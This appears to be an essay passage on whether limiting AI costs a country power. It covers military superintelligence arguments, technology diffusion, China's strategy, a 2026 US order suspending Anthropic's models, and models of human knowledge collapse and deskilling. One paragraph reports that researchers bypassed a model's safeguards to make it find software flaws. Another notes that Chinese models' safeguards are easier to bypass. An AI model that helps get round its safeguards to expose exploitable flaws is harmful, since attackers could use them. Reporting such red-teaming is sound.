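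He then argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would give as great a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. Robot factories would add an advantage in quantity. He expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, by locating submarines with better sensors, sending in swarms of tiny drones and intercepting any remaining missiles.

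By Aschenbrenner's own figures, today's lead would not be enough. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress. For it to equal 20 years, progress would have to be about 34 times as fast. He answers that in a rapid "intelligence explosion" a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly better ones, and that superhuman hacking might then shut down an opponent's forces without any new hardware. The dispute is therefore about how fast AI research would accelerate at that point and how much damage software can do alone.

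Where hardware is necessary, Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War works against his argument. The F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, eight years before the war, and the coalition's crews had trained with their equipment for years. A country that invented a better missile defence would still have to build it, install it and learn to trust it. Disarming a nuclear power is the hardest case, because the attacker has to find nearly every weapon on the first attempt and can't rehearse. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or "the many frictions that could slow things down".

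From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, yet in 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The American government had few bombs and was not willing to use them. AI might give the leading country options that are easier to use than a nuclear strike, such as disabling a power grid. But the blockade shows that a monopoly on a weapon does not always bring control over other countries.

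Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large lead partly so that it can "cash in" some of it to slow down, for example by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe. A seven-month lead would allow one such delay and leave only a month. Anyone who accepts his account has a strong reason to worry about slowing down now, but also a reason to want the option of slowing down later.

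### Who rose in past industrial revolutions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, draws nearly the opposite lesson from history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that economic leadership passes to the country that most widely spreads a general-purpose technology, one like electricity with uses in most parts of the economy, regardless of who invented it. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), Drezner, Wei and colleagues summarise his cases and dispute some of them, and Ding replies.

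On this account, Britain rose in the first industrial revolution because machinery spread through many of its industries. It had many mechanical and civil engineers, a large number of them trained through night lectures at mechanics' institutes, who worked with both scientists and entrepreneurs. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemists and dominated the chemical industry. But the United States overtook Britain, because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread across American manufacturing and American firms applied basic chemical processes in many industries. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s while Japan stagnated.

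Ding argues that broad engineering skill decided these contests. He calls the schools, institutes and university courses that produce it "skill infrastructure". A few laboratories can invent a technology, but thousands of ordinary firms need competent engineers to adapt it. He also tested the idea statistically on computing in a wider set of countries.

The Japanese case is the most contested. David Kang, an international relations scholar, argues that Japan was too small to match the United States and that its governments avoided economic reforms for decades. Japan's economy grew by only 0.97 percent a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding replies that he measures power by size and efficiency together. In the early 1990s Japan's income per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent, so its challenge was real. China's output today is about 65 percent of America's,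 and China is further behind in efficiency. Ding answers the point about size but not the one about reform, and the lack of reform could explain Japan's stagnation even if computers played no part.

Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, finds the theory persuasive about the past but of little use for policy, because people recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has spread, and because it takes decades to raise productivity. Ding answers that researchers can spot such technologies early, for instance by counting how many different fields of patents mention them. The long delay is awkward for politicians, as Drezner says, but it weakens the competitive argument, because a country that reaches the frontier a year later loses little if the gains from AI take twenty years to arrive.

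His cases fit the United States better than they fit a country that plans to import everything, because Britain and the United States were also leading inventors of the technologies they spread. Although the cases show that dominating one glamorous industry is not enough, they don't show that a country can rise on other people's inventions alone.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be the first technology to drive its own diffusion by replacing the workers who would otherwise have to adapt to it. Heim assumes something like this when describing AI systems as remote employees. If a firm can hire an AI system as it would hire a person, and the system can redesign the firm's work, then compute is the bottleneck and the country with the most chips gains the most. But if firms need skilled people to find uses for AI, check its output and rearrange their work around it, the bottleneck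 is the engineers Ding writes about. OpenAI's agents still fail at about half of the short research tasks that its unusually skilled staff give them, which favours Ding's view for now, although the agents' success rate has been rising fast.

### China's bet on use

Chinese officials have planned for a world closer to Ding's than to Aschenbrenner's. According to Chan, they aim to use AI across manufacturing, health care, education and government services, through a programme called AI Plus, rather than build artificial general intelligence. Robotics is a priority because China already makes the batteries, motors and sensors that robots need. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes the focus on deployment partly to China's awareness of its own constraints.

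After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, although it outperformed the Chinese chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, see this as further evidence that China is not racing for AI capability above all else, because it passed up the better chip. But a government preparing for a longer race without American suppliers would probably do the same.

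A plan to spread AI may not succeed. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says he thinks China is much better at innovation than at diffusion, citing its weaker software engineering and its firms' slow adoption of computing. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute notes that AI deployment remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, and that weak demand at home may push China to export what its more productive factories make. China also has fewer chips for running models, the constraint Heim emphasises.

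China's advantage is in physical production. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect China to account for about 45 percent of the world's manufacturing by 2030. If the most valuable use of AI is designing better machines and making them cheaply, China could gain more from a slightly worse model than the United States gains from the best one. Slowing down or speeding up American AI research would do little to change that.

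### Countries that buy their AI

Most countries have no frontier developer to slow down. They, and any country that gave up frontier development, may still share the gains from AI by importing the models. Singapore, where 60.9 percent of working-age people used AI at the end of 2025, and the Emirates show that a country can use AI heavily without building the leading models. Such a country gives up the profits from selling AI, but its hospitals, banks and factories can be as productive as anyone's, provided that foreign suppliers keep selling to it at a reasonable price.

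In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly that access can end. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for a small group of trusted partners, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, Americans included. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding.

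The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

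Foreign users probably lost little in those weeks, because Fable 5 was three days old when it became unavailable and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But relying on the next model became riskier. Buying from a second American company would not have removed that risk, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

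Leicht thinks such restrictions will become normal, because American companies worry about distillation and misuse and may run short of compute. He recommends that middle powers, countries with advanced economies but no frontier AI, offer sites, electricity and funding for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. If the United States broke the deal, it would lose computing power that its companies had already paid for. The June order shows a weakness in this plan. The order depended on the user's nationality, so a data centre in Milan or Osaka would not have exempted Italians or Japanese. Hosting would give a country useful bargaining power, but not control. Countries that supply something the AI industry can't do without, such as the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines, already have more bargaining power.

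Open-weight models offer a different protection, because a country that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the maker's government decides. Chinese companies supply many of the best open-weight models. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national model and the Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, where the Chinese open-weight share rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. That figure overstates their share of the whole market, because many large customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

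Graylin and Rosenwasser connect this trend to the June order. The day after it, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised its borderless access. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Developers take months to build a model, so the order can have influenced only the timing and advertising of these releases. K2-Think came out in 2025, before anyone had restricted an American model in this way. Many users had already chosen such models for their price and the freedom to modify them, and the order gave them another reason.

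Relying on Chinese models also has risks. Chan told Congress that government testers and others had found their safeguards easier to bypass. Chinese law also shapes their output on politics. The models trail the frontier by several months, which matters most in hacking and defence against it. Beijing can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but Chinese companies can stop releasing new ones, and Leicht thinks they are starting to. If capability doubles every six months, a country left with the last open model would fall behind by a further factor of four in a year. It would also need chips to run the model, and the United States controls exports of the best ones.

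Leicht argues that a country that shuts out foreign AI to grow its own leaves its firms with worse tools, so it has to protect those firms as well, and then their customers. South Korea and Taiwan protected infant industries and later returned to open competition, but they did so while growing faster than the outside world. A country that opted out of AI would be growing more slowly, and returning would become harder every year. In his account, its living standards would keep improving, but its wealth and power would shrink relative to other countries.

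Leicht argues against refusing to use foreign AI, but he doesn't want middle powers to build their own frontier models, which he thinks they can't afford. A country that followed his advice could limit AI development at home with very little loss and put its effort into getting access to foreign AI and adopting it.

### How far each limit reaches

Pacing leaves most of the path from capability to power intact if people can still use finished models freely. It slows the arrival of better models but does not remove chips, users or engineers. It could also free some chips to run existing models. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its compute for research and 40 percent to serve customers. If it moved half of its research compute to serving customers, it could run 75 percent more AI workers of the current generation. The gain would be temporary, because those workers would gradually become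 worse than the ones it would otherwise have had. There would be no gain if the company used the freed compute for safety research instead.

A country that limits its own AI is hurt most in contests where the best model wins, above all hacking. Its government could reduce the harm by giving its own defenders early access to models, but could not eliminate it if a rival caught up. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, how widely a country uses AI stops mattering, and one that limits its AI carelessly could lose everything.

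Release limits delay adoption by the length of the wait, which matters little to a firm that will take years to reorganise. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public. More than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025, so mandatory review has not prevented a competitive industry. But the reviews deal largely with content, so they are a poor guide to how much long tests for dangerous abilities would hold companies back. Beyond any delay, an order like the one of June 2026 makes foreign customers doubt the supplier. It would also lock many of the industry's own engineers out of their work. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count that puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American laboratories at up to 70 percent.

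Broad limits on AI use harm a country's competitive position most directly. In the earlier calculation, the follower's firms used AI for half their work and gained 13 percent. A rule that halved their use would cut the gain to about 6 percent, and having the world's best model would not make up the difference.

The effect of limiting AI in schools is harder to judge. The immediate economic harm is small, because pupils produce little that competes with a rival's goods. The later effect depends, as in Nelson and Phelps' model, on whether the limit makes people quicker or slower to adopt new technology. Ding's cases suggest that engineering skill matters most for adoption.

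## Limiting AI to protect human skill and knowledge

A limit on AI can preserve people's skills only if using AI makes people lose skills or fail to gain them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the most developed theory of how that could happen. According to the paper, AI can help each person who uses it and still leave society worse off in the long run, because people who get good answers from a machine stop producing knowledge that everyone else relies on. The paper is purely theoretical, so the evidence on skill loss has to come from other studies.

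### How good answers could erode general knowledge

A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works and which drugs treat it, and case-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms and history. The two are complements, meaning that each is worth more to someone who has the other. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a strong version of this, in which case-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who records every symptom correctly can't treat a disease that nobody understands.

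Effort to learn produces both case-specific and general knowledge. A doctor who works through a hard case finds out what is wrong with the patient and also learns a little about the disease. That general knowledge reaches other doctors through colleagues, articles and textbooks. Her contribution to it is tiny and mostly benefits other people, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work and considers only the patient.

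Agentic AI, which can tailor advice to a person's situation or act on it, gives the doctor an answer for her specific case, so she has less reason to work through it herself and contributes less to general knowledge. In the basic version of the model, AI itself adds nothing to general knowledge.

General knowledge also goes out of date, because new diseases, drugs and financial products keep appearing. It changes from one period to the next according to this law of motion:

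X(t+1) = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X(t) + λ × I × e(t))]

- X(t) is the stock of general knowledge in period t. It measures the precision of the community's shared understanding (1 divided by the variance of its estimate).
- e(t) is each person's learning effort.
- I is the number of people who pool what they learn.
- λ is how much a unit of effort adds to general knowledge.
- Σ² is how much the world changes between periods.

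Suppose Σ² is 0.5 and people's effort adds 1 to the stock in each period. A stock of 1 then stays at 1, since 1/(0.5 + 1/2) = 1. If AI permanently halves everyone's effort, the stock gradually falls to about 0.78. In the model, people understand the general situation if the shared estimate is within a fixed distance of the truth, and the chance of that drops from 68 to 62 percent.

AI could still be worth having in this example. Suppose it also raises the chance of getting the particular case right from 70 to 95 percent. If a good decision requires both general knowledge and getting the particular case right, the chance of a good decision rises from 48 to 59 percent. The loss of general knowledge would outweigh that gain only if people cut their effort by more than 85 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the warning applies mainly to very accurate AI that people rely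 on heavily.

### The tipping point

People would not keep their effort at half, because the stock of general knowledge affects how much effort is worth making. Acemoglu and colleagues' condition for the best choice of effort can be written as

e = [B × P(X) × m(Y)]^ε

The expression in brackets is the return to a little more effort. B is a constant, and P(X) is the chance that the community's general understanding is right. Y is how much a person knows about the case, from AI and her own work, and m(Y) is the gain from knowing slightly more, which shrinks as Y grows. The exponent ε is the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when the return changes by 1 percent.

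Better AI increases Y, which lowers the return on effort, so people make less effort. General knowledge then declines, which lowers the return again. This spiral can end in collapse only if ε is above 4. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, the amount that goes out of date each period is proportional to X², while the amount people add is proportional to X^(ε/2). If the stock falls to a tenth of its previous level, the loss per period falls to a hundredth. With ε at 2, people's contributions fall only to a tenth, so they exceed the losses and knowledge recovers. With ε at 6, contributions fall to a thousandth and the stock shrinks towards zero.

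With an elasticity above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge settles at a high level of it, while one that starts with less eventually loses it all. More accurate AI raises the amount a society needs to start with. Past a certain accuracy, the high level no longer exists, and every society eventually loses its general knowledge. The change is abrupt because the high level is still well above zero just before that point.

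| Result | Does it need an elasticity above 4? |
|---|---|
| More accurate AI lowers the long-run stock of general knowledge | No |
| Welfare eventually falls as AI becomes more accurate | No |
| A society below a threshold loses its general knowledge | Yes |
| Past a certain accuracy, every society loses it | Yes |
| A moratorium followed by a cap is the best policy | Proved only for this case |

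An elasticity of 4 is high. If the return to learning fell by 10 percent, people would cut their effort by about 34 percent. Economists usually find that working hours respond to pay with an elasticity below 1, although learning may respond more strongly than paid work. The critical value of 4 assumes that contributions to general knowledge are proportional to effort, e. If they are proportional to e^β instead, the critical value is 4/β. If β is 0.5, people still contribute a good deal when they make little effort, and the critical value is 8.

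Welfare here means the long-run value of people's decisions minus the cost of their effort. It rises with AI accuracy and then falls, though for some values of the constants it falls from the start. Extra accuracy helps less when the advice is already good, while losing general knowledge does more damage when little is left. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, describe this fall as conditional on the elasticity of effort. But the proofs show that it happens at any elasticity if AI becomes accurate enough, given a technical assumption about how much people already know about their own case. If the elasticity is low, the turning point may lie beyond any accuracy that AI reaches in practice, and nobody has estimated where it lies.

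### A moratorium, a cap or better sharing

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator make AI's case-specific advice less accurate by adding random noise to it. The regulator would first suppress the advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers past the tipping point. It would then allow the advice again but permanently cap its accuracy at the level that gives the highest long-run welfare.

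*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's short summary for a wider audience, presents the moratorium on agentic AI and the permanent cap as necessary in general. Acemoglu and colleagues derived the policy only for elasticities above 4, and they note that a society with enough general knowledge can skip the moratorium. A society that has already lost too much knowledge would not recover even under a complete ban. Below 4, the cap alone would reach the same long-run result as the two measures together, since knowledge recovers from any starting point above zero.

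The researchers judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so losses during a moratorium don't count, even if it lasts for decades. That assumption is convenient for a proof, but a government would have to weigh the good advice that people lose during those years. It would also need to know how close its society is to the tipping point, which no one has measured.

A cap would also be hard to write into law. The model separates case-specific advice from general knowledge and caps only the accuracy of the advice, but a real chatbot explains how a disease works and suggests a diagnosis in the same conversation. In medicine, a cap would mean deliberately giving some patients worse advice now so that medical knowledge is better for later patients. Kallel and El Louadi think that rules for particular professions, or warnings like those on medicines, would be easier to adopt. They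 also doubt that a country could cap accuracy on its own, which would depend on its rivals rather than on how people learn.

People could also share knowledge better through public forums, professional networks and open collections of work. In the model, this raises welfare whatever the elasticity. It makes each person's effort more useful to others, and the larger stock of knowledge gives people a stronger reason to learn. Kallel and El Louadi consider this far more promising than a cap, and it does not require making AI worse.

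But sharing knowledge offers only limited protection. Once a community is large, the level of AI accuracy it can tolerate before its shared knowledge collapses grows with the logarithm of its size. Doubling that level would require squaring the number of people who pool their knowledge, for example from a thousand to a million. If AI keeps improving quickly, better forums would mostly delay the collapse rather than prevent it.

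### When the easy option is tempting

People in Acemoglu and colleagues' model live for one period, so nobody builds up skill over a career. Fudenberg and Levine's *Taking the Easy Way Out* (2026) studies that process. Its example is a junior researcher who repeatedly chooses between a quick project with an immediate reward and a long one with a larger reward later. AI makes an unskilled researcher more likely to succeed, but she becomes skilled only by working without it.

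If the researcher had perfect self-control, access to AI could not hurt her, because she could ignore it whenever learning was worth more. Fudenberg and Levine assume instead that resisting an immediate reward takes effort, and that the effort rises with the square of the reward she gives up. AI then makes patience harder even if she never uses it. She may let AI do the long project and learn nothing, or abandon that project for a quick one that AI can do. She may even switch to a quick project she does herself, because AI has made it harder to wait for the long one's reward.

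AI can also push a researcher to become skilled. Suppose a successful quick project is worth 1, a successful long one is worth 4, and resisting the temptation of a quick project reduces her payoff by 3.5 times the square of the expected immediate reward she gives up. She succeeds half the time when unskilled and every time when skilled. Without AI, staying unskilled and doing long projects is worth 1.125 per period. Becoming skilled is worth only 1, because quick rewards are then certain and she can no longer resist them. If AI raises an unskilled researcher's chance of success to 90 percent, she can't resist quick projects even when unskilled, and staying unskilled is worth at most 0.9. If she is patient enough, she learns the skill, but she ends up worse off than she was without AI.

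Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access, which would let people use AI once they have learned the basics. These limits would affect far fewer people than a national cap and leave experienced workers with the best tools. But they would not solve the problem that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, because experienced doctors who get their answers from AI also stop contributing to general knowledge.

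The case for staged access assumes that a skilled person does better without AI than with it, which is already wrong in some tasks. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. In tasks like this, there have to be reasons to protect human skill other than getting the best answer today, such as being able to notice when AI is wrong or to work when it is unavailable.

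### Evidence on public knowledge

The most direct evidence for Acemoglu and colleagues' mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Another study that Acemoglu and colleagues cite found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in subject areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

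A fall in questions does not prove that knowledge fell by the same amount. Many of the missing questions may have been repeats, which add little. Kallel and El Louadi point out that some of the reasoning may have moved to private chats and companies' internal pages. If AI companies train on those chats, part of the knowledge could reach other users through later models, but nobody else could read or correct the original discussion.

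### Evidence from schools and software

Experiments on learning usually give some people AI while they practise and then test everyone without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with about 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. After an ordinary maths lecture, the pupils practised with different kinds of help and then sat an exam without any. According to Forked Lightning, the researchers randomised only the practice stage, so differences in the exam results should come from the kind of help pupils received. Pupils who could ask an AI tool for direct answers did better in practice but scored 17 percent lower in the exam than pupils without AI. Pupils who used a version designed as a tutor did not suffer the same loss.

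Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 for 30 months as they started using AI of their own accord. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in these pupils' results with changes among pupils who never used AI. After six months, users' homework scores were 18 percent higher and they finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. Their scores in the entrance exams for high school and university were also lower, by 24 and 18 percent respectively, once the effect had fully developed after about two years.

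These are very large effects. The monthly exam result amounts to 1.4 standard deviations of pupils' average scores, or roughly half that when measured subject by subject, as in most education studies. Even the smaller figure would move an average pupil down to about the 24th percentile. But AI may not have caused all of this loss. A pupil who was losing interest in school might have started using AI just as their scores began to fall, and the comparison would wrongly attribute the lower scores to AI. The starting dates may also be inaccurate because pupils reported them themselves, although teachers had asked them to check when they had registered with each tool.

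The harm came mostly from how pupils used AI. About 81 percent of users finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without AI and scored well, which suggests that AI did the homework for them. The other users spent as long on homework as pupils without AI and had similar exam results. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent by June 2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers were adapting. Banning pupils from handing in AI's work, or having them do more schoolwork in class, would target this problem more precisely than capping AI's accuracy.

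Some studies of students find no harm from AI, or a benefit. Strömberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. At UMass Amherst, exam scores did not differ measurably between 29 students in an economics course who used AI under structured guidance and 28 in a parallel class who did not use it. With so few students, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. In both studies, teachers or researchers controlled how the students used AI, whereas the Chinese pupils chose for themselves.

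Adults can also fail to learn when AI does the work. Fudenberg and Levine report a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, who randomly gave some software engineers AI assistance. The engineers with AI understood the material less well and gained fewer skills, without finishing significantly faster. Those who delegated their tasks entirely learned the least. This result bears closely on Ding's view that a country's rise depends on having many competent engineers, but the experiment measured what people learned during one task, and a career offers many more chances to learn.

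### Evidence from doctors

Experienced people may lose skills when they use AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

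Zhou is cautious about the result because the patients before and after differed in sex and in how many were sedated. The researchers adjusted for this, but other differences may remain. They also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. Doctors found cancer in 0.8 percent of examinations before and 1.2 percent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

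In a Norwegian trial, by contrast, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) concluded that using AI had neither improved nor weakened doctors' own skills. Their paper, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after a period of using AI. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 31.9 percent before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. The apparent gain after AI almost vanished once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination. For the six experienced doctors, the shares were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes the results of another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring too.

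Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between Poland and Norway. In Poland the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31 percent after adjustment, while the Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. One possible reason is that the Norwegian count left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would not show a decline limited to the smallest growths. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, AI's benefit was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres, including those of 5 or less. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have had little reason to depend on it.

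Patients may still gain from AI while it is in use. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without. That eight-point gain is larger than the six-point loss in Poland. However, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may exaggerate the benefit if doctors in the groups without AI were already used to working with it. A hospital might avoid most of the loss by keeping the AI and having doctors regularly practise without it.

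### Objections to the model

People have worried about new tools for thinking since at least Plato, who had Socrates warn that writing would make people forgetful. Kallel and El Louadi note that printing spread general knowledge and that calculators did not eliminate mathematicians. They argue that this history should make people more sceptical of new alarms, but do not think it settles the matter. Earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted what people had worked out, while agentic AI can do the reasoning itself.

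Another objection is that AI adds to general knowledge. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has given biologists a large public stock of new results. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model. If AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in each period, the stock can no longer fall to zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. In the earlier example, halving people's effort reduced what they added each period by 0.5, so AI would have to add 0.5 to keep the stock at 1.

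This reply is weak because it treats AI's contribution to general knowledge as fixed while its advice improves. The same advances that make AI a better adviser probably also make it a better researcher. When Kallel and El Louadi let that contribution grow with accuracy, general knowledge can rise as AI improves. This is most likely in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether a new result is right. It is less likely where checking takes years, as it often does in medicine, so a limit that makes sense for one profession could be harmful in another.

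AI could also help people pool what they know, for example by turning a programmer's fix into a clear public guide. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the effective number of people who share knowledge grows exponentially with AI's accuracy, at a rate η. General knowledge still vanishes in the model as AI approaches perfect accuracy if η is below ε/2. Nobody has measured η either.

The equations also keep AI's accuracy constant as general knowledge declines, although AI learns largely from what people have written. If its advice got worse as that knowledge aged, people would have a reason to start learning again, which could slow or stop the collapse. Kallel and El Louadi consider worsening AI advice the most distinctive sign to look for in fields where people depend heavily on AI.

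People may not cut their effort by much. Doctors and lawyers have to qualify, and they risk lawsuits if they stop thinking. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that compulsory training makes effort less elastic, which makes a tipping point less likely. However, *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a model in which low-skilled people reduce their effort as AI assistance increases even if they think ahead, though they still make more effort than short-sighted people with low skill. The Chinese pupils' shorter homework time shows that effort can fall, but not how elastic it is, because nobody knows how much AI reduced the return to working unaided.

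People might also put the time they save into harder problems. Studies of office workers and customer service agents have found that AI makes them faster, but did not measure whether they used the time saved to produce knowledge that others could share. The effects may also differ between people. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) presents a model, fitted to economic data, in which one group stays highly skilled while another comes to depend on AI completely. The split among the Chinese pupils looks similar, since most apparently had AI do their homework while a minority kept working.

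Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no older people in it. Everyone in it is identical and learns only to solve their own problem. In real societies, she argues, grandparents and senior professionals spend much of their time passing on what they know, and they do not stop because AI gives good advice. Their contribution would rule out total collapse, as AI's fixed contribution does in the extended model. She would rather create jobs in which experienced people check and correct AI's output than make AI less accurate.

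Her point rules out a fall to zero, but general knowledge could still settle at a much lower level. Today's senior experts learned their work as novices, often on the routine tasks that AI now does. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a paper by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level tasks can slow long-term economic growth, because beginners learn less from experts at work. If too few beginners gain that experience, fewer and fewer people would be able to check AI's work as today's experts retire.

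## Whether human skill can be protected while rivals automate

Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse describes one society that has no rivals. According to step 5 of the competitive argument, a real government's rivals would undo whatever skill it tried to protect. Kallel and El Louadi make this objection to the proposed cap on AI's accuracy. They write that no private developer has a reason to make its own product worse, and that "any unilateral restraint is competitively self-defeating". They add that a state with the leading models has little interest in a rule that limits what models can do.

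In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Thiemo Fetzer explains why the United States in particular would resist reforms to protect human knowledge. American companies, and to a lesser extent British ones, specialise in selling information and predictions through finance, media, marketing, consulting and data brokerage. They profit from case-specific knowledge, while hardly anyone profits from maintaining general knowledge. Fetzer wants public institutions that reward people for checking claims, and strict limits on collecting personal data. But those reforms would weaken the companies through which the United States exerts much of its influence abroad, which he calls a "catch 22".

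These arguments explain why a government might not act, but they don't show what would happen to people's skills if it did. "Self-defeating" could mean only that the country's firms would lose customers, which repeats step 4. Step 5 also claims that the country's doctors and engineers would lose their skills anyway, and neither source gives the premise needed to support that.

### What the objection assumes

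The missing premise is easiest to see in an example with invented numbers. Suppose a country's output is G × (1 + a), where a is the accuracy of the AI its people use, from 0 to 1, and G is its general knowledge. In the long run, people who rely on AI learn less, and general knowledge settles at

G = 1 − d × a²

where d measures how much damage accurate AI does. The protected country caps a at 0.5, and its rival lets a rise to 1. Both start with G = 1.

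| | Protected country | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Long-run output if d = 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.0 |
| Long-run output if d = 0.1 | 1.46 | 1.8 |

The outcome depends on d, and nobody has measured d or anything like it. If d is 0.5, the rival loses half of its general knowledge, and its better AI doesn't make up for the loss. If d is 0.1, it loses only a tenth and stays ahead for good. The two countries end up level when d is about 0.31. If d is below 0.2, the cap would be a mistake even for a country with no rivals, because output keeps rising as accuracy rises to 1.

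The objection therefore holds only if AI can replace the human knowledge it displaces, or if the rival's early lead becomes permanent. To include replacement in the example, we can let AI add to general knowledge directly, in proportion to its accuracy, as Kallel and El Louadi suggest. With d at 0.5, the rival would stay ahead if its AI restored more than half of the knowledge its people stopped producing. That is hard to achieve in medicine but much easier in mathematics, where AI now proves major theorems.

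The other possibility depends on how long the protected country takes to overtake its rival. Suppose d is 0.5 and each country's general knowledge closes 5 percent of the remaining gap to its long-run level every year. The rival would then lead for about 19 years. Even if the protected country were right about AI's effect on learning, its policy would appear to be failing during that time, and voters might abandon it. A rival with a decisive military lead could also use it before being overtaken.

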